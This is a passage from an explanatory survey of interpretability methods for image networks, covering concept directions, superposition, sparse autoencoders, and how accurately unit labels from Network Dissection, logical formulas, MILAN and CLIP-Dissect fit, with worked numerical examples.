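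Single-unit scores are still informative. In the fifth layer, units with a higher IoU for a concept also tended to get larger weights in its combination. This correlation was statistically significant for 82% of concepts, compared with only 47% in the first layer. A late unit labelled "dog" is therefore usually one of the larger contributors to the dog direction, even though the best unit scored an IoU of zero on many images of a dog, often because its activation never reached the threshold.

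Each concept now has a list of weights, so one can compare the directions of two concepts, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) among the segmentation directions, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) among the classification directions. The same layer of the same network therefore seems to group animals with other animals for segmentation and with their parts for classification. This means the choice of task can decide which kind of hierarchy one reads from the distances between concepts.

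All these combinations depend on people's labels. A direction that identifies dogs well shows that a weighted sum can extract information about dogs from the layer. It doesn't show that the later layers extract that information in the same way.

### Directions from a few example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method that needs no outlines and no fixed list of concepts. To test whether stripes affect a network's "zebra" score, a researcher collects perhaps 30 pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The researcher runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in a chosen layer. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector for stripes is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped pictures.

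The next step measures whether moving along this direction raises the class score. Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, $h_k$ the function that turns them into a score for class $k$, and $v$ the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity is

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v$$

where the gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the score rises with each activation. Take a layer with two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so a small step towards stripes would raise the score. The method, called TCAV for "testing with concept activation vectors", reports the share of images in a class for which $S(x)$ is positive. It ignores the size of the effect, so a score of 100% is compatible with a very weak influence on every image.

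Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, each time comparing the concept's pictures with different random ones. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 50%. In two widely used networks, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

A vector can also contain more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues made one from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes. The vector had presumably picked up the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. This risk is smaller in Broden, where outlines at least separate people from clothes.

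A single direction may not fully describe a concept, because the direction that detects it can differ from the direction in which it moves the activations. Suppose that stripes add (1, 0) to the activations of two units and that grass adds (1, 1). Measuring stripes without interference from grass requires weights of (1, −1), which give 1 for stripes and 0 for grass, but stripes move the activations along (1, 0). *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) estimates both directions for each concept. A concept activation vector comes from a classifier, so it is good for detecting a concept, but a step along it may not have the same effect as adding the concept to the picture.

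### Three features in two units

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a unit that responds to circles, squares, and the colours pink and red, in a model that processes both images and text. The explanatory graph splits a mixed filter's responses according to where they occur on an object, but that can't help with a unit that responds to red circles and pink squares anywhere.

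A unit could be polysemantic for two reasons. The layer might have enough axes for all its features, but the features' directions might not line up with the units, as in the rotation experiment. The right rotation would then separate the features. Or the layer might represent more features than it has units, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. No rotation can then give each feature its own axis. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* takes its mixed unit as strong evidence of superposition, but one such unit could have either cause.

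Superposition sounds impossible, since two numbers can't in general encode three. It works if the features seldom occur together. Let two units represent features A, B and C by three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When several features are present, the two activations are the sum of their directions. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the sums are 1 for A and −½ for each of B and C. ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, so the layer recovers all three values exactly.

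| Features present | Activations of the two units | Values read for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each is read at half strength, and when all three are present, the layer looks the same as when none are. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 95% of the inputs with any feature have only one, and the scheme rarely fails. If each is present half the time, only 43% of those inputs have just one. Neither unit belongs to a single feature, since one unit's activation changes with all three features and the other's changes with both B and C.

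Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to see whether they would learn such arrangements. One network had to pass five features of unequal importance through two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five as a pentagon. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had units, because they had no way to remove the interference.

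These networks learned from artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks. Still, there is some reason to expect superposition in image networks. Features such as a dog's head or a lamp are absent from most positions in most photographs, so they are rare in the required sense. Fong and Vedaldi also point out that a layer usually has far fewer units than a complex scene has concepts.

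Superposition can explain how the results of the rotation experiment and Net2Vec can both be correct. ReLU encourages features to align with single units, but there are too few units for every feature to have its own, so some features don't align. We would then expect some units to respond to one concept, others to respond to several, and many concepts to be better represented by several units than by one.

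### Giving the features more room

If a layer has more features than units, a description of it needs more axes than the layer has. A sparse autoencoder supplies them. It is a small network trained on another network's activations, and it has a middle layer that is usually much wider than the layer under study. For an activation vector $a$ it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

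and training adjusts the weights so that $\hat a$ comes close to $a$ while only a few entries of $z$ are above zero. In the simplest version, the training error is

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer entries active. Each entry of $z$ is a new unit, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. No labels enter the process. In the triangle example, a sparse autoencoder with three new units could give one to each of A, B and C.

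The penalty also shrinks the entries that remain active, as *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. A common alternative, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Its drawback is that an image of a plain wall gets as many active entries as an image of a crowded street.

Early results on convolutional networks were mixed. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that directions from a sparse autoencoder were more interpretable than single units, but that K-means, an old method that sorts activations into clusters, did better still. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had found units there that respond to curves at particular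 orientations, but some orientations were missing. The autoencoders filled some of these gaps by recovering detectors that the network represented as combinations of units, which a unit-by-unit search could not find. Other new units separated the responses of polysemantic units.

Most recent work uses larger models. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares the units a sparse autoencoder learns with the original units in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. It scores each unit by how similar pairs of images are, according to a separate image model, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. A unit that responds only to koalas scores close to 1. People who saw the top images for two units and chose the set more focused on one thing agreed with the score in 79% of cases.

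The best original unit in the last layer scored 0.01. The best unit in a sparse autoencoder no wider than that layer scored between 0.57 and 0.82, depending on the type. About 90% of the autoencoder's units scored higher than the original ones.

This contrast probably exaggerates the improvement. The original units scored 0.0135 on average, with a standard deviation of no more than 0.0004 in any layer, and thousands of units are unlikely to mix concepts to so nearly the same degree. More likely, they are somewhat active for nearly every image, which brings the weighted average close to the similarity of any two random images. In that case, a unit could score higher simply because it is active for fewer images. When a different model is used to measure similarity, the gap is much smaller: the original units in the last layer average 0.48, and the new ones average between 0.54 and 0.62.

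Single units in CLIP are also an easy baseline for sparse autoencoders to beat. The version tested is a transformer, and most of the activations came from its residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues list the residual stream among the representations without a privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect its individual axes to be meaningful. The convolutional units that Bau and colleagues labelled do have a privileged basis, so the large advantage of sparse autoencoders over single units in CLIP can't be assumed to hold for AlexNet or VGG-16.

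Greater sparsity also makes the reconstruction less complete. With only one new unit active per image, the average score was 0.37, but the reconstruction explained only 31% of the variation in the activations. With 50 active, it explained 75%, but the average score fell to 0.07. A set of high-scoring units may therefore leave out much of what the layer represents.

A more demanding test is whether the new units match concepts that people have marked. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that small groups of new units consistently matched a concept better than the best single unit. One reason is that a concept may be split across units, with "striped belly" becoming one unit for stripes and another for bellies. The researchers also made pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and then a striped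 one, and checked whether the matching units switched on or off as they should. Wider autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to do worse on these pairs. With more units to choose from, it is easier to find one that fits the labels by coincidence. Moderate sizes gave the best compromise between the two tests.

Whether one unit or several best capture a concept also depends on the autoencoder's design. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures how well units pick out a concept with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. For "tench", a kind of fish, the best single ReLU unit scored 0.446, while five units that all had to be active together scored 0.768. Of 15 concepts from images and text, 13 had their best ReLU score with several units. But when TopK autoencoders were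 included, a single TopK unit gave the best result for 12 of the 15. A TopK unit is active only if its value is among the largest in the layer, so even a concept that seems to belong to one unit may depend on many others.

### Separating the general from the specific

Sparse autoencoders have trouble when one concept includes another, as "tennis" includes "tennis racket". A picture of a racket should activate the units for both concepts, but training penalizes each active unit to keep the representation sparse. The autoencoder can reduce this penalty by building the tennis direction into the racket unit and leaving the tennis unit off whenever a racket is visible. Researchers call this absorption. Someone reading the tennis unit's label would not guess this exception.

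Nested autoencoders, named Matryoshka after the Russian dolls, are meant to prevent it. They put the new units in a fixed order and require several reconstructions of the same activations: one from a small group at the beginning, another from a larger group that contains it, and so on up to the full set. If $z_{1:m}$ keeps the first $m$ units and sets the others to zero, the reconstruction error is

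$$\sum_{m\in M}\lVert a-W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{1:m}-b\rVert^2$$

where $M$ lists the group sizes. The smallest group can't afford a unit for rackets, so it does best with broad features such as tennis, and these have to stay active for rackets because the small group must reconstruct those pictures too. Later units can add the detail. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives this as the reason why early units become general and later ones specialise.

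*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a nested autoencoder on artificial data from a toy model with known parent and child features. The nested autoencoder recovered these features almost perfectly, with the parent active whichever child was present, while an ordinary autoencoder mixed parents with their children. For real images, *CFM* trains a nested autoencoder with 8,192 units in six groups, the smallest with about 65 units. This autoencoder explains roughly 73% of the variation in CLIP's features for image patches.

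This kind of hierarchy is a classification, and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compares it with the biological one. The researchers trained a nested autoencoder on photographs of living things and sized its groups of units to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each unit, they took the 16 images that activated it most and found the lowest taxonomic rank shared by each pair, scoring phylum as 2, class as 3 and order as 4. The average scores from the first group to the last were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06.

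The researchers see a correlation with the human taxonomy, and later groups are more specific overall. But the three units in the first group, which was the right size to represent kingdoms, were more specific than those in the second, and the five group averages span little more than one level of the tree. The autoencoder learned a tendency to go from general to specific, but it hardly learned the biological ranks.

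Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out requirements for a proper hierarchy of this kind. The parent should be active whenever one of its children is, and usually at least as strongly. When the parent is active, a child should often be active too. Children of the same parent should resemble each other, and stronger evidence for a child should go with stronger evidence for the parent.

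Grandien and colleagues applied these tests to current autoencoders trained on visual data and found that the features generally offer a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that absorption systematically damages them. Absorption can also be gradual, with the tennis unit staying active but weakening as the racket unit grows stronger. A weak or inactive parent unit is therefore poor evidence that the general concept is absent from an image, especially when the image contains a clear example of a more specific concept.

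## How accurate is a unit's label?

Network Dissection assigns the label "bullring" to unit 106 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The label's IoU of 0.05 is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a bullring detector. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) found that the unit responds to sports fields in general, including volleyball courts, baseball stadiums and tennis courts. Bullrings do activate the unit, so the label isn't exactly false, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it.

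Labels can be inaccurate partly because Network Dissection chooses from a fixed list of concepts. If the right concept is missing, it assigns a different one. Mu and Andreas describe a unit that responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes. These all have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails, so any single label from its list will name one of the objects and miss the feature they share.

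The labels also fit loosely. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) measured the fit in the last layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18. On average, only 14% of the area where a unit was strongly active lay on the concept in its label, and the unit was strongly active on only 15% of the concept's area. The active area overlapped the concept in 58% of the images that contained the concept, but in only 14% of all the images where the unit was strongly active. A typical unit labelled "bakery shop" would therefore respond to most pictures of bakery shops, but also to a larger number of pictures of other things. The averages appear to include units below the 0.04 cut-off, so the labels that Network Dissection accepts probably fit somewhat better.

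### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas allow a label to be a formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A pixel satisfies this formula if it is labelled water, river or both, and is not blue. The formula marks a region in each image, as a single concept does, so the same IoU measures how well that region matches the unit's mask.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels, bullrings cover 8,000 and tennis courts cover 6,000. Bullrings and tennis courts never overlap, and each shares 3,000 pixels with the mask. Suppose also that 4,000 of the bullring and tennis court pixels outside the mask are brown, while none of those inside it are.

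| Label | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| bullring | 3,000 | 15,000 | 0.20 |
| tennis court | 3,000 | 13,000 | 0.23 |
| bullring AND tennis court | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| bullring OR tennis court | 6,000 | 18,000 | 0.33 |
| (bullring OR tennis court) AND NOT brown | 6,000 | 14,000 | 0.43 |

OR helps here because it adds overlap faster than it adds area outside the mask. AND NOT helps by removing area outside the mask.

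Trying every formula is impractical, because roughly 1,200 concepts and three ways to attach each new one (OR, AND, and AND NOT) give about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. It first scores each concept on its own, as Network Dissection does, and keeps the ten best. It then attaches every other concept to each of these in all three ways, scores the results, and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

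The mean IoU across all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-18 was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten, a rise of 68%. Unit 106's IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. Its ten-concept formula lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings.

Longer formulas also distinguish between units that Network Dissection gives the same label. With single concepts, fifteen units had the label "pool table" and twelve had "house", and only 42% of the labels belonged to just one unit. With formulas of three concepts, 97% did.

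Mu and Andreas then read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 responded to things with related names, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names, such as the objects with vertical rails. The remaining ten responded to a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue. These judgements depend on the reader, who might not notice the rails that make "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" meaningful.

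### Is a longer formula a better explanation?

A higher IoU doesn't settle this, because extra concepts raise the score easily. Let $I$ be the current overlap and $U$ the current union. Using OR to add a region with $i$ new pixels inside the mask and $e$ outside it raises the IoU whenever

$$\frac{I+i}{U+e}>\frac{I}{U},\qquad\text{that is, whenever}\qquad \frac{i}{e}>\frac{I}{U}$$

At the mean IoU of 0.059, a new region qualifies if about 5.6% of it lies inside the mask. That is well above the 0.5% expected by chance, but up to 94% of the added region can lie where the unit isn't strongly active. A concept with only a few labelled images could also reach 5.6% by coincidence, and the search chooses from more than a thousand concepts. The scores are reported on the same images the search used, so they don't show how much of the gain is coincidence.

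La Rosa and colleagues compared single concepts with formulas of three concepts, using several measures besides IoU:

| Average over units | One concept | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Share of the active area that lies on the label | 14% | 15% |
| Share of the label's area that is active | 15% | 18% |
| Share of images with the label that show an overlap | 58% | 53% |
| Share of images with strong activation that show an overlap | 14% | 14% |

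With longer formulas, IoU rises by more than half, but the other measures hardly improve. This can happen because IoU tends to be higher when the label's total area is close to the unit's active area. If 30% of the active area lies on the label but only 5% of the label's area is active, the IoU is 0.045. If both shares are 17.5%, their average is the same but the IoU is 0.096. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing a region of the right size. La Rosa and colleagues attribute it to the length of the formulas.

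There is some evidence that the formulas also capture more than noise. Mu and Andreas measured how accurately the network classified the images on which each unit was active. Accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31), and the correlation grew with formula length. If the extra concepts only fitted noise, adding them should have weakened the correlation. However, the correlation is across all the units in the layer, so any particular clause in a formula could still be wrong.

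Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it may discard a low-scoring candidate that would have led to it. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, designed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula. For each partial formula, their algorithm calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach, and drops the partial formula only if this is below a score that another formula is certain to achieve. With formulas limited to three concepts, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161.

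The different formulas had similar scores. For the affected ResNet-18 units, the mean IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search. Most pairs of formulas contained different concepts, so two labels with different meanings can fit a unit almost equally well. It is therefore risky to rely heavily on the exact wording of a formula, even an optimal one.

Some formulas imply things that can't be checked against the images in the dataset. One unit had the label "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that it responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which marks the same pixels, and so has the same IoU, but does not exclude ball pits in dining rooms.

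### Activations below the threshold

Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas describe only the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations. A unit might respond strongly to windmills and more weakly to closets, and neither method would include closets in the label. La Rosa and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary and report that lowering it produces more colour labels and fewer object labels.

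La Rosa and colleagues' alternative, clustered compositional explanations, covers all activations above zero. K-means clustering sorts these into five ranges, and a beam search finds the best three-concept formula for each range. Searching five times would take too long with the original method, which needed over an hour per unit. They therefore estimate each formula's score first and compute it exactly only if the estimate is high enough, which cuts each search to under two minutes.

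| Activation range | Mean IoU | Share of the active area that lies on the label | Units with a "default" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The lowest range has by far the highest IoU, but its labels are nearly worthless. They are formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across units. La Rosa and colleagues got labels of this kind for every range when they ran the algorithm on networks with random, untrained weights. They use the term "default labels" for the labels the search returns when there is no concept to find.

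The score is high because both regions are large. If a unit's mask and a label each cover a random half of all pixels, they overlap on a quarter of the pixels and together cover three quarters, so their IoU is 0.33 by chance. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can't exceed 0.005 by chance. An IoU of 0.09 in the highest range is therefore much better evidence than 0.27 in the lowest. A single cut-off such as 0.04 makes sense only for masks of similar size.

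The middle ranges are more informative. For many units, weaker activations match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones match more specific objects. The weaker activations often surround the object that produces the strong ones. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in more specific settings as its activation rises. Other units match unrelated concepts in different ranges, as unit 368 does with windmills, closets and amusement parks.

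La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five ranges and judged about 85% of them to be polysemantic, though they say this judgement is subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31% in the highest range. Some increase was inevitable, because La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as consistent only if its labels for all five ranges were related.

The researchers tested whether the weaker activations matter to the network by masking one range at a time and counting how often the predicted scene changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking any of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. A description limited to the top 0.5% therefore leaves out activations that affect the result. It is still a reasonable choice if only one range can be described, because that small share of activations has about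 as much effect as one of the five full ranges.

### Labels in ordinary language

A longer formula still can't contain a concept that nobody has labelled. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit instead of choosing from a list. The researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks and collected the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted. Three people described what the regions for each unit had in common, which produced 60,000 descriptions. One model learned from these to estimate $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe a set of regions $E$ with the phrase $d$. A second model learned $p(d)$, the probability of the phrase for any unit at all. For a new unit, MILAN generates 50 candidate phrases and picks the one with the highest value of

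$$\log p(d\mid E)-0.2\,\log p(d)$$

The second term favours specific phrases. Suppose "water" has a probability of 0.10 for a unit's regions and 0.05 for units in general, while "splashes of water" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "water" scores −1.70 and "splashes of water" scores −1.14. MILAN would choose the longer phrase even though people are slightly less likely to use it for this unit.

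The researchers compared each method's labels with human descriptions of units in a network left out of training, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are with a language model. Across four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and the logical formulas between 0.01 and 0.03. The formulas scored low partly because a chain of ORs doesn't resemble a sentence. The version of Network Dissection used also had a larger vocabulary than the formulas had.

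MILAN's mistakes are harder to predict than those of a method with a fixed list of concepts. It labelled a unit that responds to brass instruments "noodle dishes" and one that responds to sea life "similar color patterns". It labelled a unit that responds to crowds "athletes", which describes the context instead of the highlighted region. The researchers call the descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy".

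Noisy descriptions can still help researchers find units to examine by hand. Researchers searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "eyes" and found 142 units selective for faces in networks trained on photographs with blurred faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original photographs. Some of the 142 appeared to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces, categories that nobody had to list in advance.

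*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without using human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to score how well each of the 20,000 most common English words fits every image in a collection. It also records each unit's average activation on each image. A unit's label is the word that best fits the roughly 100 images that activate it most, after a deduction for words that would also fit many other units in the layer.

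Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, whose classes are known. They used a ResNet-18 trained on 365 kinds of scene, 267 of which also appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 58% of the units for those 267 classes, and Network Dissection to 44%, although only Network Dissection used Broden's labels for the images. Hidden units have no known correct label, so the researchers judged CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 of them by eye and found that 65.5% were a good match. CLIP-Dissect was also faster, labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with 56 minutes for MILAN and more than 4 hours for Network Dissection.

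CLIP-Dissect can also name things that are missing from its images. Using a collection with no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog output units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird output units. It identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP scores them as somewhat similar to herons. This removes a limitation of labelled datasets, but a label can then be a guess from resemblance. The researchers could check these guesses because they knew each output unit's class, but they couldn't do the same for a hidden unit.

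CLIP-Dissect loses information about location because it averages each activation map into one number. It can't distinguish a unit that responds to the lamp in a bedroom from one that responds to the bed, if the same photographs activate both. Oikarinen and Weng say that this makes simple visual patterns harder to identify. The method also depends on what CLIP has learned, and they expect it to perform poorly on specialised material such as astronomical images. Anyone can check a Network Dissection label by looking at the outlines, but a MILAN or CLIP-Dissect label comes from another network whose errors are hard to trace.

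### Testing the labels

MILAN's agreement with people shows that it describes a unit's top 15 images roughly as a person would, but not that the description predicts what else activates the unit. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests this by giving the label to an image generator. If the label is "submarine", the generator makes a set of submarine pictures, and the test compares the unit's activations on these with its activations on ordinary photographs. One score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does. A random label would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. A second score is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs.

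Kopf and colleagues first tried the test on output units, for which they knew the right label. In four networks, the right labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had one between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested labels for 50 units in a late hidden layer of each of six networks. Besides MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, they included INVERT, which needs no outlines and picks the concept whose images the unit best separates from other images.

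| Network and training | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's labels score close to random here, although they agreed best with people in MILAN's own evaluation. Many of them are phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that an explanation should be easy to understand. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. The comparison doesn't include Network Dissection.

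Scores were also lower in the early layers of a ResNet-18 than in the later ones, for every method tested. This fits the earlier finding that people accepted far fewer of Network Dissection's labels in AlexNet's first layer than in its fifth. Early units may respond to patterns that are hard to put into words.

A label that is too narrow can still score high on this test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds to pets, so it is active for the dogs and the cat.

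| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Showing people a unit's top images and asking whether the label fits measures only the first of these shares, so for a unit that responds to cats and dogs, "animal" does as well as "pet". Bau and colleagues tested Network Dissection's labels this way, so some of the labels their raters accepted may be too broad. Testing a label with pictures generated from it has the opposite weakness, because it can miss that a label is too narrow. If the same unit were labelled "dog", the generated pictures would all activate it, and the test would not reveal that it also responds to cats. For a polysemantic unit, a label that names only one of its concepts could get a perfect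 score.

The researchers turned this example into two checks for 18 ways of scoring a label. In the first, they took a concept that fits a unit and randomly removed it from half of the images that had it, which makes the label too narrow. In the second, they added the concept to random images until twice as many images had it, which makes the label too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. The table gives the share of units for which each score fell noticeably, averaged over eight settings with image and language models.

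| Score | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation between activation and label | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Active images that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC as used in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Only five scores, including IoU and correlation, passed both checks. Most failures involve rare concepts. If only a few images in a thousand show a dog, removing half of the dog labels barely changes the unit's average activation on images without the label, and its average on images that keep the label is as high as before. The difference between the two averages therefore stays almost the same.

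IoU's success supports Network Dissection's way of ranking labels for a unit, but not its 0.04 cut-off. The checks test whether a score falls when a label gets worse, and the best label on the list can still fit badly.

*LINE* (2026) still uses CoSy as a benchmark, although CoSy failed one of the checks. LINE labels units with the help of a language model and generated pictures, so it may have an advantage on CoSy, which also uses generated pictures.

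*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also compares the scores on units with known concepts, such as output units. The researchers scored every pairing of a unit with a label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, CoSy's AUC 0.76, the difference in average activation 0.70, and a score based only on the most active images 0.67. The researchers suggest that correlation does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations, while IoU uses a threshold to reduce each one to active or inactive, and no single threshold suits every unit.

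## How does an explanatory graph separate and link part patterns?

If a filter responds to an animal's head in some photographs and to its leg in others, the explanatory graph gives each response its own node. Network Dissection and the methods that followed it describe a unit with one label or formula, which here would at best be "head OR leg". The graph separates the responses by their positions relative to other parts, because a head keeps roughly the same distance and direction from the ears and neck in most photographs, as a leg does from the hoof and belly.

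Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, had already used stable positions to find parts without labels. They recorded one location per filter in each image, the pixel that most affected the filter's output, and then selected filters whose locations kept a steady offset from a common centre. With only one location per image, a filter that responds to both heads and legs would seem to jump around the animal, so this selection would tend to leave it out. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, organised the patterns inside a network as a graph, but people first had to mark the parts on 3 to 12 objects. The explanatory graph needs no marked parts and allows many patterns per filter, but unlike Simon and Rodner's method, it needs photographs cropped to the animal.

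### The number of nodes

Zhang and colleagues built their graph of VGG-16 from the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth of its thirteen convolutional layers. They gave every filter 40 nodes in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two. Each layer has 512 filters, so the graph has 512 × (40 + 40 + 20 + 20) = 61,440 nodes. For two residual networks they used three layers, which by the same calculation gives 15,360 nodes.

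*Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* calls the graph a compression of the network's activation maps. For an image 224 pixels wide, the four VGG-16 layers produce about a million activation values, or roughly 16 for each node. The graph replaces these values with a list of which patterns are present and where.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many patterns each filter contains. The graph doesn't show this directly, because the researchers choose the number of nodes before learning starts and use the same number for every filter in a layer. If a filter has only two patterns, several of its 40 nodes could describe the same one, since no rule requires the nodes to differ.

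### Activations as points on a map

To find the patterns, Zhang and colleagues normalise the activations and then treat an activation map as a collection of points scattered over the image. An activation of 3 counts as three points at that position, and a negative activation counts as none. Points can be fractional, so ten positions with an activation of 0.3 count as much as one position with an activation of 3.

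This makes the task similar to an ordinary clustering problem. A mixture model assumes that the points come from several sources, each of which scatters points around its own centre. Fitting the model means finding the centres that make the observed points most likely. Here the sources are the filter's nodes, plus a noise component for activations that fit none of them.

Let $F(p)$ be the filter's activation at position $p$, with negative values set to zero, and let $P(p)$ be the probability that the model gives to a point there. For one filter and one image, the model's fit is

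$$\prod_{p}P(p)^{F(p)},\qquad P(p)=\frac{1}{N+1}\Big(P(p\mid\text{none})+\sum_{V=1}^{N}P(p\mid V)\Big)$$

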